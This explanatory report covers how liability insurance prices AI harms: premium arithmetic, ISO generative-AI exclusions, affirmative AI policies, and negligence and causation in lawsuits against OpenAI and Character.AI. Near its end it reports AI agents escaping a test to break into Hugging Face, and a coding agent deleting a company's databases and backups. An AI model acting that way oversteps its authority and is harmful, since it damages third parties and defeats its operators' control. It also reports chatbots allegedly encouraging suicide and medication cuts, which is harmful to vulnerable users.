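# How liability insurance for AI harms affects the pricing and perception of AI risk

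## How does insurance turn a possible harm into a price?

Liability insurance pays the damages a business owes others for harm it has caused, and usually pays the lawyers who contest the claim. The business pays a yearly price, the premium, and the insurer takes on the uncertain bill. Insurance for AI harms works the same way for losses that an AI system causes, for example by giving a customer dangerous medical advice. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the models, may want this insurance. So may deployers, which use those models in their own products or work, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website.

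Insurers have started to sell policies that cover AI harms and, on a larger scale, to remove AI losses from ordinary policies. Some people hope the resulting prices will be a sober measure of how dangerous AI is, because an insurer that guesses wrong loses money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that markets can gather information about a new danger and adjust what companies pay accordingly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. How well a premium measures danger depends on what goes into it, and a good part of any premium is unrelated to danger.

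### From an injury to a bill

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 of complications of epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to cut her medication and hide the plan from her doctors. *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, in Business Standard, describes this case and earlier suits by the parents of two teenagers who died by suicide and by a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking medical help. The Wans' allegations remain unproven. OpenAI says their daughter was using an older version of ChatGPT, and it has denied responsibility in the case of one of the teenagers, Adam Raine.

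A liability insurer pays compensation for an injury only if somebody makes a legal claim and then wins in court or reaches a settlement. In one small case, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report led by AIUC, uses this case as its standard example of an unreliable system. A harm may never reach an insurer if nobody can sue over it or if the party responsible has no money to pay.

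In an invented case, a chatbot on a clinic chain's website tells a patient to halve a dose, and the patient ends up in hospital. The clinics settle for $1.4 million. Their policy has a deductible of $100,000, the part of a loss that the customer pays first, and a limit of $1 million, the most the insurer will pay. So the clinics pay the first $100,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the clinics pay the remaining $300,000. Some policies also leave the customer a fixed share of the middle layer. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a computer simulation of firms adopting AI, models cover in this way.

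The clinics paid their premium before any of this happened, possibly years before. Litigated liability claims take three to ten years to pay out, according to *Premium Foundations*, a chapter by Frees, Garrido and Sahasrabuddhe in an open actuarial textbook, so an insurer that sells a policy in 2026 has to estimate claims it may not pay until the 2030s. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), an introductory text from the Casualty Actuarial Society, contrasts this with a can of soup, whose maker knows what it cost before putting it on the shelf.

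### What goes into the premium

Werner and Modlin start from one equation, in which the premium must equal the sum of four forecasts: losses, the cost of handling claims, the cost of selling and running the policies, and profit.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use chatbots to deal with customers. Each firm has a 1% chance in any year of a $1 million claim, and no chance of any other claim. Expected claims, the chance multiplied by the cost, are $10,000 per firm per year. An insurer that charged exactly $10,000 would have nothing left to pay its staff, and a run of bad years would eventually bankrupt it.

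Suppose, then, that claim handlers and office costs come to $1,200 per firm. Brokers' commissions and premium taxes rise with the premium, and take 20% of it. Investors want a return that works out at 10% of the premium. Since those two items are shares of a number that the actuary does not yet know, the actuary divides by what is left after taking them out:

premium = ($10,000 + $1,200) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = $16,000

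| Part of the premium | Amount per firm |
|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10,000 |
| Claim handling and office costs | $1,200 |
| Commissions and premium taxes (20%) | $3,200 |
| Return on the insurer's capital (10%) | $1,600 |
| Total | $16,000 |

Each firm buys a limit of $1 million, so the premium rate (the yearly premium divided by the limit) is 1.6%. Treating that rate as the chance of a claim would overstate the chance by 60%. The loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, should average 62.5%.

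Most of the charge for uncertainty is part of the $1,600. Claims will exceed premiums in some years, so the insurer needs its investors' money, called capital, to pay them. If it holds 50 cents of capital for every dollar of premium, investors want 14% a year after tax, and tax takes 30% of profits, the charge is 14% × 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 10% of the premium. The worked example in *Premium Foundations* uses a 12% return, which gives a charge of 8.6%, or 6.1% after accounting for the interest the capital earns.

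Insurers need to hold more capital for riskier cover, even when the expected claims are the same. Some pricing rules include this directly by adding a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely losses scatter around their average. One of the 1,000 firms and a firm that faces a 0.1% chance of a $10 million claim both have expected claims of $10,000, but their standard deviations are about $99,500 and $316,000. An insurer that adds 1% of the standard deviation will therefore charge the first firm about $1,000 extra and the second about $3,200. This matters for AI because many of the harms that people fear most are rare and very large.

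Trout and colleagues propose a formula for AI insurance with much the same structure. They multiply the severity of a failure by its probability and by how heavily the customer uses the system, adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and divide by one minus the profit margin. The formula is only schematic and has no term for expenses, which a working insurer would have to add.

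### Why a thousand firms are easier to insure than one

An insurer with a single customer is gambling, because it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100 times the expected claims in the other. With 1,000 firms it expects ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, meaning one firm's accident doesn't affect the chance of another's, it will see between four and 16 claims in about 96 years out of 100. The standard deviation of the total is about 31% of its average, and with 100,000 firms it would be about 3%. Insurance companies can exist because of this effect, the law of large numbers, which makes total claims more predictable relative to their average as the number of customers grows.

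The insurer needs capital to pay claims in years when premiums fall short. In the same example, the 1,000 firms pay $16 million in total. Expenses take $4.4 million, which leaves $11.6 million for claims. The insurer therefore loses money in any year with 12 or more claims, which will happen in roughly three years out of ten. With $8 million of capital, it can pay for up to 19 claims. It would fail if there were 20 or more, which should happen about once in 300 years.

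Loss ratios also vary widely from year to year in real markets. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) cites a French risk managers' association, which put the loss ratio for cyber insurance of medium-sized companies at 45% in 2020, 36% in 2021 and 100% in 2022. The average is about 60%, close to the invented example, but an insurer that based its prices on the first two years alone would have set them too low for 2022.

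This pricing assumes that the insurer's 1% estimate is roughly right and that the firms' losses are independent. If the true chance is 2%, expected claims are $20,000 per firm against a premium of $16,000, and insuring more firms only increases the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes independence among its conditions for insurability, along with accidental losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and a price that both sides can accept. If all 1,000 chatbots run on one model and that model develops a fault, the insurer could face $1 billion of claims in a year when it expected $10 million. Insurers call claims that arrive together like this correlated losses.

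### How insurers narrow what they take on

A policy usually limits what the insurer will pay in a year as well as on each claim. If the clinics had two $1.4 million settlements in one year, the first could use up the annual limit and leave them to pay all of the second.

An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from the cover. An insurer might agree to pay for mistakes in how the clinics set up their chatbot but exclude mistakes that come from the underlying model, which the clinics rent from a developer. Trout and colleagues favour such exclusions for now, because they prevent a fault in one popular model from causing claims on many policies at once. They concede that an insurer often cannot tell the two kinds of mistake apart without detailed technical records, so disputes over what is covered arise when the clinics make a claim.

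Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. The company insuring the 1,000 firms could pay a reinsurer to cover every claim after the fifteenth in any year. It would then need less capital and would pass the reinsurer's charge on to the firms. The price of a chatbot policy therefore depends partly on how risky reinsurers think AI is and how well they have done in other markets.

### What the customer does, and what the customer knows

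Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Suppose a nurse's spot checks on the clinics' chatbot cost $8,000 a year and cut the chance of a $1 million claim from 2% to 1%. The checks save $10,000 a year in expected claims, so clinics without insurance should pay for them. Clinics with full insurance at a flat premium save $8,000 by stopping the checks, and the insurer bears the extra risk. According to Trout, the size of the problem depends mainly on the policy's limit, since a higher limit leaves the customer with less to lose. Insurers can respond by requiring deductibles, basing premiums on the checks, monitoring the customer, or refusing to sell coverage.

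Adverse selection arises before a policy is sold, because the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the others. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms filter their chatbots' answers and have staff review the doubtful ones, which gives them a 0.5% chance of a claim, while the other half do neither and have a 1.5% chance. The average is still 1% and the premium is still $16,000, but the careful firms have expected claims of only $5,000, and many of them will decide that the policy is a bad buy. If they all leave, the remaining firms have expected claims of $15,000 each, and by the same formula as before the insurer must charge them about $23,100 each. If the insurer could recognise the careful firms, it could cover them for about $8,900 each.

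### Estimated, priced and perceived risk

People use "risk" for several things that need separate names here. Estimated risk is what an analyst or underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms) believes about how likely and costly a harm is. In the example, that is a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. Priced risk is what an insurer charges to cover the harm, if any will, which in the example is $16,000 a year. Perceived risk is how dangerous customers, investors or the public think something is, and most of them will never have seen the estimate or the price.

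The price of insurance can change even when insurers' estimates of the risk do not. If a run of hurricanes reduced insurers' capital and investors then wanted a return of 21% instead of 14%, the capital charge would rise from 10% to 15% of the premium, and the chatbot policy would go from $16,000 to about $17,200. Insurers call a period of rising premiums and scarce cover a hard market, and a period of falling premiums and easy terms a soft one. In a soft market, the price of AI cover could fall even as underwriters grew more worried about AI.

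Estimates of risk can also change without affecting the price. A firm whose ordinary liability policy neither mentions nor excludes AI may install a chatbot halfway through the year. An underwriter who heard about it might well think the firm riskier, but the premium stays the same. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that act with little or no human oversight) as of March 2026, though AIUC sells the explicit cover that would replace it and has an interest in the figure being high.

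Perceived risk can change even when insurers' estimates do not. A reader who learns of the Wan lawsuit may trust today's ChatGPT less, although OpenAI says the case concerns an older version. Insurance can also lower perceived risk. Trout and colleagues hope that insurability will serve as "a mark of confidence" in an AI system, and the clinics could post a notice on their website saying that an insurer covers the chatbot. Patients might then feel safer even though the chatbot's advice had not changed. The notice would be evidence about the chatbot's risk only if the insurer had examined the chatbot before selling the policy and would have rejected a worse one or charged more for it.

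## Which AI harms can be insured today, and at what price?

Most businesses that have insurance for AI harms in late 2026 have it by accident, through silent cover in their ordinary liability policies. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That matches AIUC's estimate for AI agents. Both companies would earn money if explicit policies replaced silent cover.

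### Cover that insurers never priced

American businesses usually hold several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim. A commercial general liability policy pays when a business's accidents injure people or damage property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. Errors and omissions policies cover mistakes in professional work, and directors and officers policies cover claims against executives. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for buyers of insurance, matches AI harms to the policies that might pay for them:

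| AI harm | Policies that might pay |
|---|---|
| A self-driving vehicle causes an accident | General liability, product liability |
| A hiring tool discriminates against applicants | Employment practices, directors and officers |
| A company overstates what its AI can do | Directors and officers, cyber |
| A system misuses people's biometric data | Cyber, technology errors and omissions, general liability |
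| A logistics platform fails and interrupts supplies | Cyber, property |

Insurers can contest all of these. A lawyers' overview in National Law Review lists likely objections, including that harm from an AI system isn't an "occurrence" (the general liability term for an accident) and that a consultant who relied on AI output wasn't exercising professional judgment. A business with silent cover may therefore learn what its policy covers only after a lawsuit.

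The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, also cited by CSIS, found that underwriters collect little information on how their customers use AI.

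The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a bleaker assessment of ordinary policies in October 2025. It compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 13 as available and nine as limited. Many of these gaps have little to do with AI, although CSIS presents them as a sign that insurers are retreating. An employment policy wouldn't cover a factory injury caused by a human either, and a business needs only one policy that covers a given loss. The important gaps are the risks that no ordinary policy covers. CSIS reports that some AI risks are in this group, and that only specialist policies cover patent infringement.

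### The exclusion forms

An insurer can end silent cover by attaching an exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal. Most American insurers don't write such wording from scratch. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, publishes standard forms, and one law firm's estimate, which PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeats, is that these underpin about 82% of US property and casualty policies. In January 2026 three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect:

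| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

If a hardware chain's chatbot told one customer to mix bleach with ammonia and told another that a rival shop's owner was a convicted fraudster, CG 40 47 would remove cover for both the poisoning and the defamation, while CG 40 48 would remove cover for only the defamation. CG 35 08 applies to a separate kind of cover, for products already sold and work already finished. That cover matters to builders because defects often appear after they have left the site.

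ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. ChatGPT clearly fits this definition, but a credit-scoring model that returns a single number might not, depending on whether a court considers the number a "response". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that there was still no leading case on how courts would read these exclusions.

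The words "arising out of" also matter, because they don't require AI to be the main cause of the harm. The exclusion could apply to a contractor who used AI for only one estimate on a job, if that estimate contributes to a later claim. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, gives this example in Rosanes's article *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

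W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much wider exclusion for its directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, whether or not the AI generates content. According to CSIS, the insurer can invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. Insurance Journal reports that the wording also excludes claims that a policyholder failed to spot content someone else made with AI. An accountant who accepted a forged invoice could therefore lose cover if the forger had used an image generator. Hamilton, another insurer, has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

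### How many policies contain an exclusion?

Trades Coverage searched state insurance filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. It had found none in mid-2025. The law firm Hunton describes the 2,369 as filings for general liability policies in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, but Rosanes, describing the same research, reports it as the number already in force across several kinds of policy.

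These are counted per state, so an insurer that files one form in 30 states can produce 30 records. Far fewer companies are involved. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, and seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings that Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, analysed between January and April. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in that analysis were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a claim has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. A business with one of these exclusions could keep cover for a small AI claim but lose it for a very large one.

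Regulators have put up little resistance. The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) cites lower figures from Insuraviews, with just over 41% approved and less than 1% rejected. Pending filings probably explain the difference, since so few had been rejected. In states with "file-and-use" laws, an insurer can treat a form as approved if the regulator doesn't object in time, so some approvals involve no active decision. When regulators rejected filings, they objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws.

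Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which the insurer may attach only to its riskiest customers' policies or never use. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI were likely to increase but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. In October 2026 an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. If other insurers do the same, many of the 2,369 records show only that an insurer keeps its forms up to date.

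There is no public count of policies that contain an AI exclusion, and the best evidence, accounts from people in the market, suggests that adoption is at an early stage. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In November, Hunton's lawyers referred to a "limited rollout" and advised policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data breaches, which insurers can also use against AI claims. Before the forms took effect, the co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but that doesn't seem to have happened. Berkley may be further along. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, say it has already applied its absolute exclusion to three product lines.

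McMullin expects competition to keep some insurers from imposing broad AI exclusions, because almost every customer now uses AI and could switch insurers. In an October 2026 letter to leading insurers, the head of brokerage at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" and said that Marsh would recommend that clients find another insurer if theirs imposed one. Brokers have an interest in broad cover because it is easier to sell, but Marsh also controls enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously.

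Some insurers reduce AI cover by setting a sublimit, which is a lower maximum payout for one type of loss within a larger policy. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the example of a cyber policy with a $5 million limit that would pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. A customer comparing quotes might see only the $5 million.

If an insurer adds the CG 40 47 exclusion to a policy and leaves the premium alone, the customer pays the same amount for less cover. Insuring its AI risk used to cost nothing extra and now costs whatever a separate policy does, even if no one has estimated the risk. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that underwriters who couldn't use them might refuse to insure the customer at all.

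### Policies that cover AI by name

A smaller group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which names AI losses and sets a price for them. These policies differ mostly in what has to happen before the insurer pays.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a level of accuracy for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system performs worse. Munich Re has used this approach for an AI tool that screens mortgages. A company spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that coverage limits go up to $50 million.

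Suppose a policy covers a lender if its AI tool misjudges more than 2% of applications. If the tool misjudges 3%, the lender can claim without waiting for a lawsuit. If it misjudges only 1%, but one of those mistakes leads to a $5 million discrimination suit, a policy with only this trigger pays nothing. An error-rate trigger makes the risk much easier to measure, and the premium then reflects average performance more than the chance of a single terrible error.

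Armilla sells policies that Chaucer and Axis Capital underwrite through Lloyd's. The risks covered include underperformance, hallucinations (false statements that an AI system generates), other inaccuracies and breaches of regulations. CSIS reports a limit of up to $25 million per customer.

Testudo, also affiliated with Lloyd's, launched its product in January 2026 for medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Big “I” described the policy before the launch as covering financial losses that AI errors cause to others, defamation and intellectual property claims, bodily injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of data. CSIS gives no limit for it. The policy is claims-made, so it pays for legal claims that arrive while it is in force. An occurrence policy instead pays for harm that happened during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes much later. Claims-made cover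 reduces the insurer's long wait to learn what its policies will cost, but leaves the customer with more of the uncertainty. A business that drops the policy in 2027 normally has no cover for a lawsuit in 2028 over something its chatbot told a customer in 2026, unless it has paid for an extension.

AIUC insures each customer for up to $50 million, according to CSIS, which names the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as a policyholder but doesn't describe what triggers coverage. Trout and colleagues explain that AIUC's own researchers favour excluding faults in the underlying model for now.

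Other insurers add AI to policies they already sell. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. In October 2024, AXA XL made a narrower addition to its cyber policy, covering data poisoning (deliberate corruption of the data used to train a model), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. The addition is available only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so a firm that only uses ChatGPT doesn't qualify. CSIS gives no separate limit for either insurer's AI cover.

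Testudo's rules on customers are nearly the reverse of AXA XL's. It accepts firms that use someone else's AI but refuses firms that build AI. According to the pre-launch description, it also refuses firms that customise a developer's model to make their own product. Both insurers might therefore refuse a small company that adapts a rented model into, say, a tenancy-advice service. Such companies are common, and they may have to rely on silent cover under a technology errors and omissions policy.

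Some insurers exclude AI from some policies and cover it in others. Chubb has filed to exclude AI from ordinary policies, but it also takes part, with Beazley and Munich Re, in an arrangement with Google Cloud that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools, according to National Law Review's *2025 Insurance Year in Review*. An insurer may be unwilling to cover whatever AI its customers use but willing to cover one company's tools on terms it has set itself.

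Hunton's lawyers found gaps in the affirmative policies too. Some cover only a model that the customer has "declared and scheduled", and only for its declared purpose, so a firm whose supplier replaces the model mid-year could lose its cover without noticing. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A strict reading could exclude nearly every large language model, and Anthropic itself concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models produce. Infosecurity Magazine adds that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once, which protects the insurers from correlated losses.

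AI policies are also not available to everyone. Trades Coverage found no separate AI policy for contractors from an admitted insurer, meaning one that a state licenses and whose policy forms the state reviews. By contrast, when ISO removed cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy cyber insurance to fill the gap.

### What the cover costs

Insurers advertise their limits more readily than their prices. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that standalone AI policies across the market have limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Sellers include Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker.

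PYMNTS doesn't report which premiums go with which limits, so the premium rate is unknown. Two hypothetical pairings from within those ranges show how much it might vary. A business that pays $500 a year for a $2 million limit has a premium rate of 0.025%, while one that pays $500,000 for a $50 million limit has a rate of 1%, which is 40 times as high. If both insurers expect to spend 62.5% of premiums on claims, like the insurer of the 1,000 chatbot firms, the first premium would pay for one full-limit loss every 6,400 years and the second for one every 160 years.

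A premium of a few hundred dollars can't reflect much knowledge of the customer. The chatbot insurer spent 7.5% of its premium on claim handling and office costs, which is $37.50 on a $500 policy. That is too little to examine an AI system, so insurers must base their lowest prices on broad categories, such as the customer's industry and size. The same share of a $500,000 premium is $37,500, enough for some testing, so only the prices of expensive policies could reflect much information about a particular system.

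The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, and more than two-thirds said they would accept premiums at least 10% higher for policies that explicitly cover generative AI. They might not pay that much when actually buying a policy, and the survey doesn't show that a 10% increase would be enough to cover the claims.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

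Brokers told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, but that the developers' potential losses are far larger than those policies were meant for. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon. This is the most specific figure for AI cover, and it is six times the largest limit that Munich Re or AIUC offers. CSIS's account of the report gives neither the premium nor the harms covered.

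Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times as large as OpenAI's reported insurance cover. CSIS says Anthropic is paying the settlement from its own balance sheet and mentions no contribution from an insurer. Insurers may have refused the claim, or Anthropic may never have had a policy that would have covered it. CSIS adds that Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

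Both companies have also reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that belongs to the firm it insures. If OpenAI put $500 million into a captive and then lost a $500 million lawsuit, the captive would pay, but OpenAI's shareholders would still bear the loss. A captive can be useful because it sets money aside before a loss, can bring tax advantages, and can buy reinsurance from outside companies. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. But outsiders can learn very little about a company's risk from a premium it pays to its own subsidiary. They would need to see the price that an independent reinsurer charges the captive.

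### Changes since AI agents broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few weeks later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company in a similar test. CSIS, writing after these incidents, says insurers are reacting by adding exclusions. The main evidence is that ISO is preparing exclusions for AI agents. But Verisk confirmed that work on July 10, which was 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably wasn't the cause. In October, a Verisk spokeswoman said the company was still weighing such exclusions. Insurers would also have to file the new forms with state regulators and then decide whether to use them.

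Existing policies may not cover losses caused by AI agents, even without a new exclusion, because cyber insurance usually assumes an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted its production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials and nobody had attacked the company, so it isn't clear that a typical cyber policy would pay. In a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim is in a stronger position than the company that operates the agent, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts. The victim's cyber policy may well pay, since typical wording covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, and insurers had not widely adopted AI exclusions in cyber policies by December. The operator's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover an attack on somebody else. Its errors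 and omissions policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which may be hard to establish if the agent acted on its own.

CSIS reports that a review of the Hugging Face attack, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

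Two insurers have since announced cover that deals with AI more directly. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will start selling a standalone policy on January 1, 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, as Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported in November. An "AI Incident" triggers the policy, and this includes an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. That wording seems to fit the PocketOS deletion, which involved no intruder. The policy can pay the customer's own costs, such as misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI usage, as well as claims by other people for discrimination, infringement, injury or property damage.

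Coalition, another cyber insurer, followed in early December with additions that expand its AI cover and make it explicit, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Even Marsh, in the October letter opposing exclusions, accepted that agents and autonomous decisions create "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers and insurers will have to work out together. The insurers' changes are all to policy wording. National Law Review's account of the Cowbell policy gives neither a limit nor a premium, so it doesn't show whether insurers now charge more to cover an agent than a chatbot.

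## Which AI harms does liability law leave out of the price?

Liability insurers cover harm only when it leads to a legal claim, so the law determines how much of AI's risk can affect premiums. Requiring firms to buy insurance wouldn't change that. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that premiums will stop tracking risk if gaps in the law or weak enforcement spare AI companies from paying for harm.

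### What a careful company owes

Most accident law applies one of two rules. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an economist's survey of the subject. Strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

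The two rules can produce very different premiums for the same danger. Suppose each of the 1,000 chatbot firms has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million injury. Suppose too that courts would blame a firm's carelessness for four injuries in ten, and that the other six would have happened even with reasonable care. With the same expenses and profit margin as before, the yearly figures per firm are:

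| Rule | Expected claims | Premium | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | $4,000 | about $7,400 | $6,000 |

Patients are in equal danger under both rules, but the premium under negligence is less than half as high. The real gap might be smaller, because lawyers in negligence cases have to argue about how careful the firm was. Shavell expects negligence to produce fewer cases but more expensive ones. He also cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar victims receive.

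In Shavell's simplest model, the premium under negligence would be zero, since every firm would take the care that courts require and nobody would be liable. Real firms buy insurance partly because employees slip up and courts make mistakes. A premium under negligence therefore depends on how well an underwriter can predict what a court will consider reasonable care. Predicting this is difficult for AI. In a letter quoted in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, Anthropic told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research". Since claims take years to resolve, an underwriter also has to guess what a later jury will think a developer should have done.

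In negligence cases, courts also tend not to ask whether a risky activity was worth doing at all. Weil, a law professor who favors using liability to control AI risk, compares AI companies to a driver who runs somebody over. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, he argues, a court would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests on a model, but not whether the developer should have released it. If a criminal then got around the safeguards and used the model for an enormous scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. In the example above, every additional chatbot adds $6,000 a year of expected harm that neither the firm nor its insurer pays for.

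### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Under both rules, the victim must show that the defendant caused the harm. Shavell's example is a polluting factory, which is liable for the cancers it caused but not for other cancers in the same town. Harm from a conversation with an AI is often harder to trace to its cause than harm from a chemical.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists American lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of contributing to suicides, a murder in Connecticut, a mass shooting at Florida State University and an attempted poisoning. OpenAI has an obvious defence in the violent cases, because another person chose to act. It has also contested causation in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in 2025. Its lawyers argued that, to the extent anything could be called the cause, his own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed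 to the harm.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, face a similar problem. They allege that over three months ChatGPT led their son from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and didn't alert anyone when he asked about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and identified the conversations as a contributing factor. OpenAI can still argue that the investigation may have missed other causes.

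The link is more direct in the Wan lawsuit, which *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) dates to October 27. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT wrote a schedule that cut Bowen Wan's medication to zero over about 25 days, and that the level of the drug in her body after death was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. Her parents' lawyers also need to show what OpenAI should have done differently. They point to its published rules for its models, which don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* calls this the novel part of the case. The comparison gives the jury a specific precaution that OpenAI knew how to take, which helps under negligence and under product liability, where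 courts often ask whether a safer design was possible.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, and underwriters didn't learn how much liability for such a death costs.

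The most serious allegations might not affect the price of insurance even if a court accepted them. Habib's parents and two other plaintiffs filed three suits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Trout notes that companies can insure against accidents but not against their own intentional attacks. OpenAI's insurers might therefore have to pay if a court found the company careless, but OpenAI might have to pay the whole bill itself if the court found that it acted deliberately.

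If only one in four people injured by a chatbot could prove it, the insurer would expect a quarter as many claims as injuries and set a lower premium. Ordinary damages compensate only the person who sued. Shavell explains that courts could correct for the missing claims by dividing the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay, which here would mean awarding $4 million for a $1 million injury.

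### What European law changes

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make proof easier for claimants. It would have let courts sometimes presume that a careless AI company had caused the claimant's harm. The EU never adopted it (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*), and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Negligence claims over AI in Europe still depend mostly on each country's own law.

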